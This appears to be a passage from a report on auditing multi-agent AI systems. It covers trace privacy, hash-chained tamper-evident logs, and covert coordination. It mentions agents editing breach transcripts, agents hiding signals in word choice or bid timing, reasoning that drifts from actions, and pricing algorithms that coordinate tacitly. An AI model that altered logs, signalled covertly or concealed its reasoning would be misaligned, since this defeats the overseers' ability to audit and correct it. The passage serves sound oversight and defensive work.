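Detailed traces also create privacy risks. If an agent reads a medical record and passes it to two others, the log may contain several copies, some of them visible to engineers who had no access to the original. Deleting the record from the main database would not remove those copies. Firms can replace names with codes, restrict access to the full text and delete it after a set period, but each measure makes investigations harder. If the firm had deleted the text of its traces after two weeks, nobody could have found the phrase "for this invoice only" in April.

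Companies can also analyse data without letting staff read it. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, privacy constraints prevented the researchers from manually inspecting the underlying data, so they had to rely heavily on Claude's classifications.

### Protecting the log

A trace is poor evidence if the agents it describes can edit it, as agents did with some of the transcripts from the July breach. A separate system should therefore write the log, and the agents should have no permission to change it.

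A firm can make later changes detectable with a hash, a short code calculated from a piece of text. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(entryᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

If someone alters an entry in a hash-chained log, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor who holds a copy of the final hash can recalculate the chain and detect the change. This method doesn't reveal whether an entry was false when the software wrote it, or whether an action never reached the log. Mishra and Sharad similarly note that without a rule for what a missing label means, an investigator can't tell whether an action had no delegation or its record is incomplete.

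### Influence without readable messages

Agents may also influence one another in ways that people reading the log can't follow. The Gradient Institute describes how agents could hide signals in their choice of words or the timing and size of their bids. In one experiment it cites, GPT-4o agents playing repeated games developed simple signalling strategies of the kind that hidden communication would need.

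Software can rewrite each message in different words before passing it on, which blocks many hidden signals but not all. Rewriting can also remove something important, such as the condition in Harlow's email, so a trace should include both versions.

Written reasoning also has limits, because it may not match the process that led to an action. Training can widen this gap, as in a Google run that accidentally penalized reasoning, so the institute recommends keeping monitors' scores out of training rewards. It also warns that models trained to work efficiently as agents could drift away from human language. Developers would then have to choose between faster communication and communication that people can check.

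One system can influence another without sending it a message. The institute cites a study of German petrol stations, in which margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms weren't language models and had no explicit way to communicate, but each could respond to the others' prices. A monitor that searched for suspicious messages would have found none. An investigator with a record of every price and the time it changed could at least test whether one station's prices regularly followed another's.
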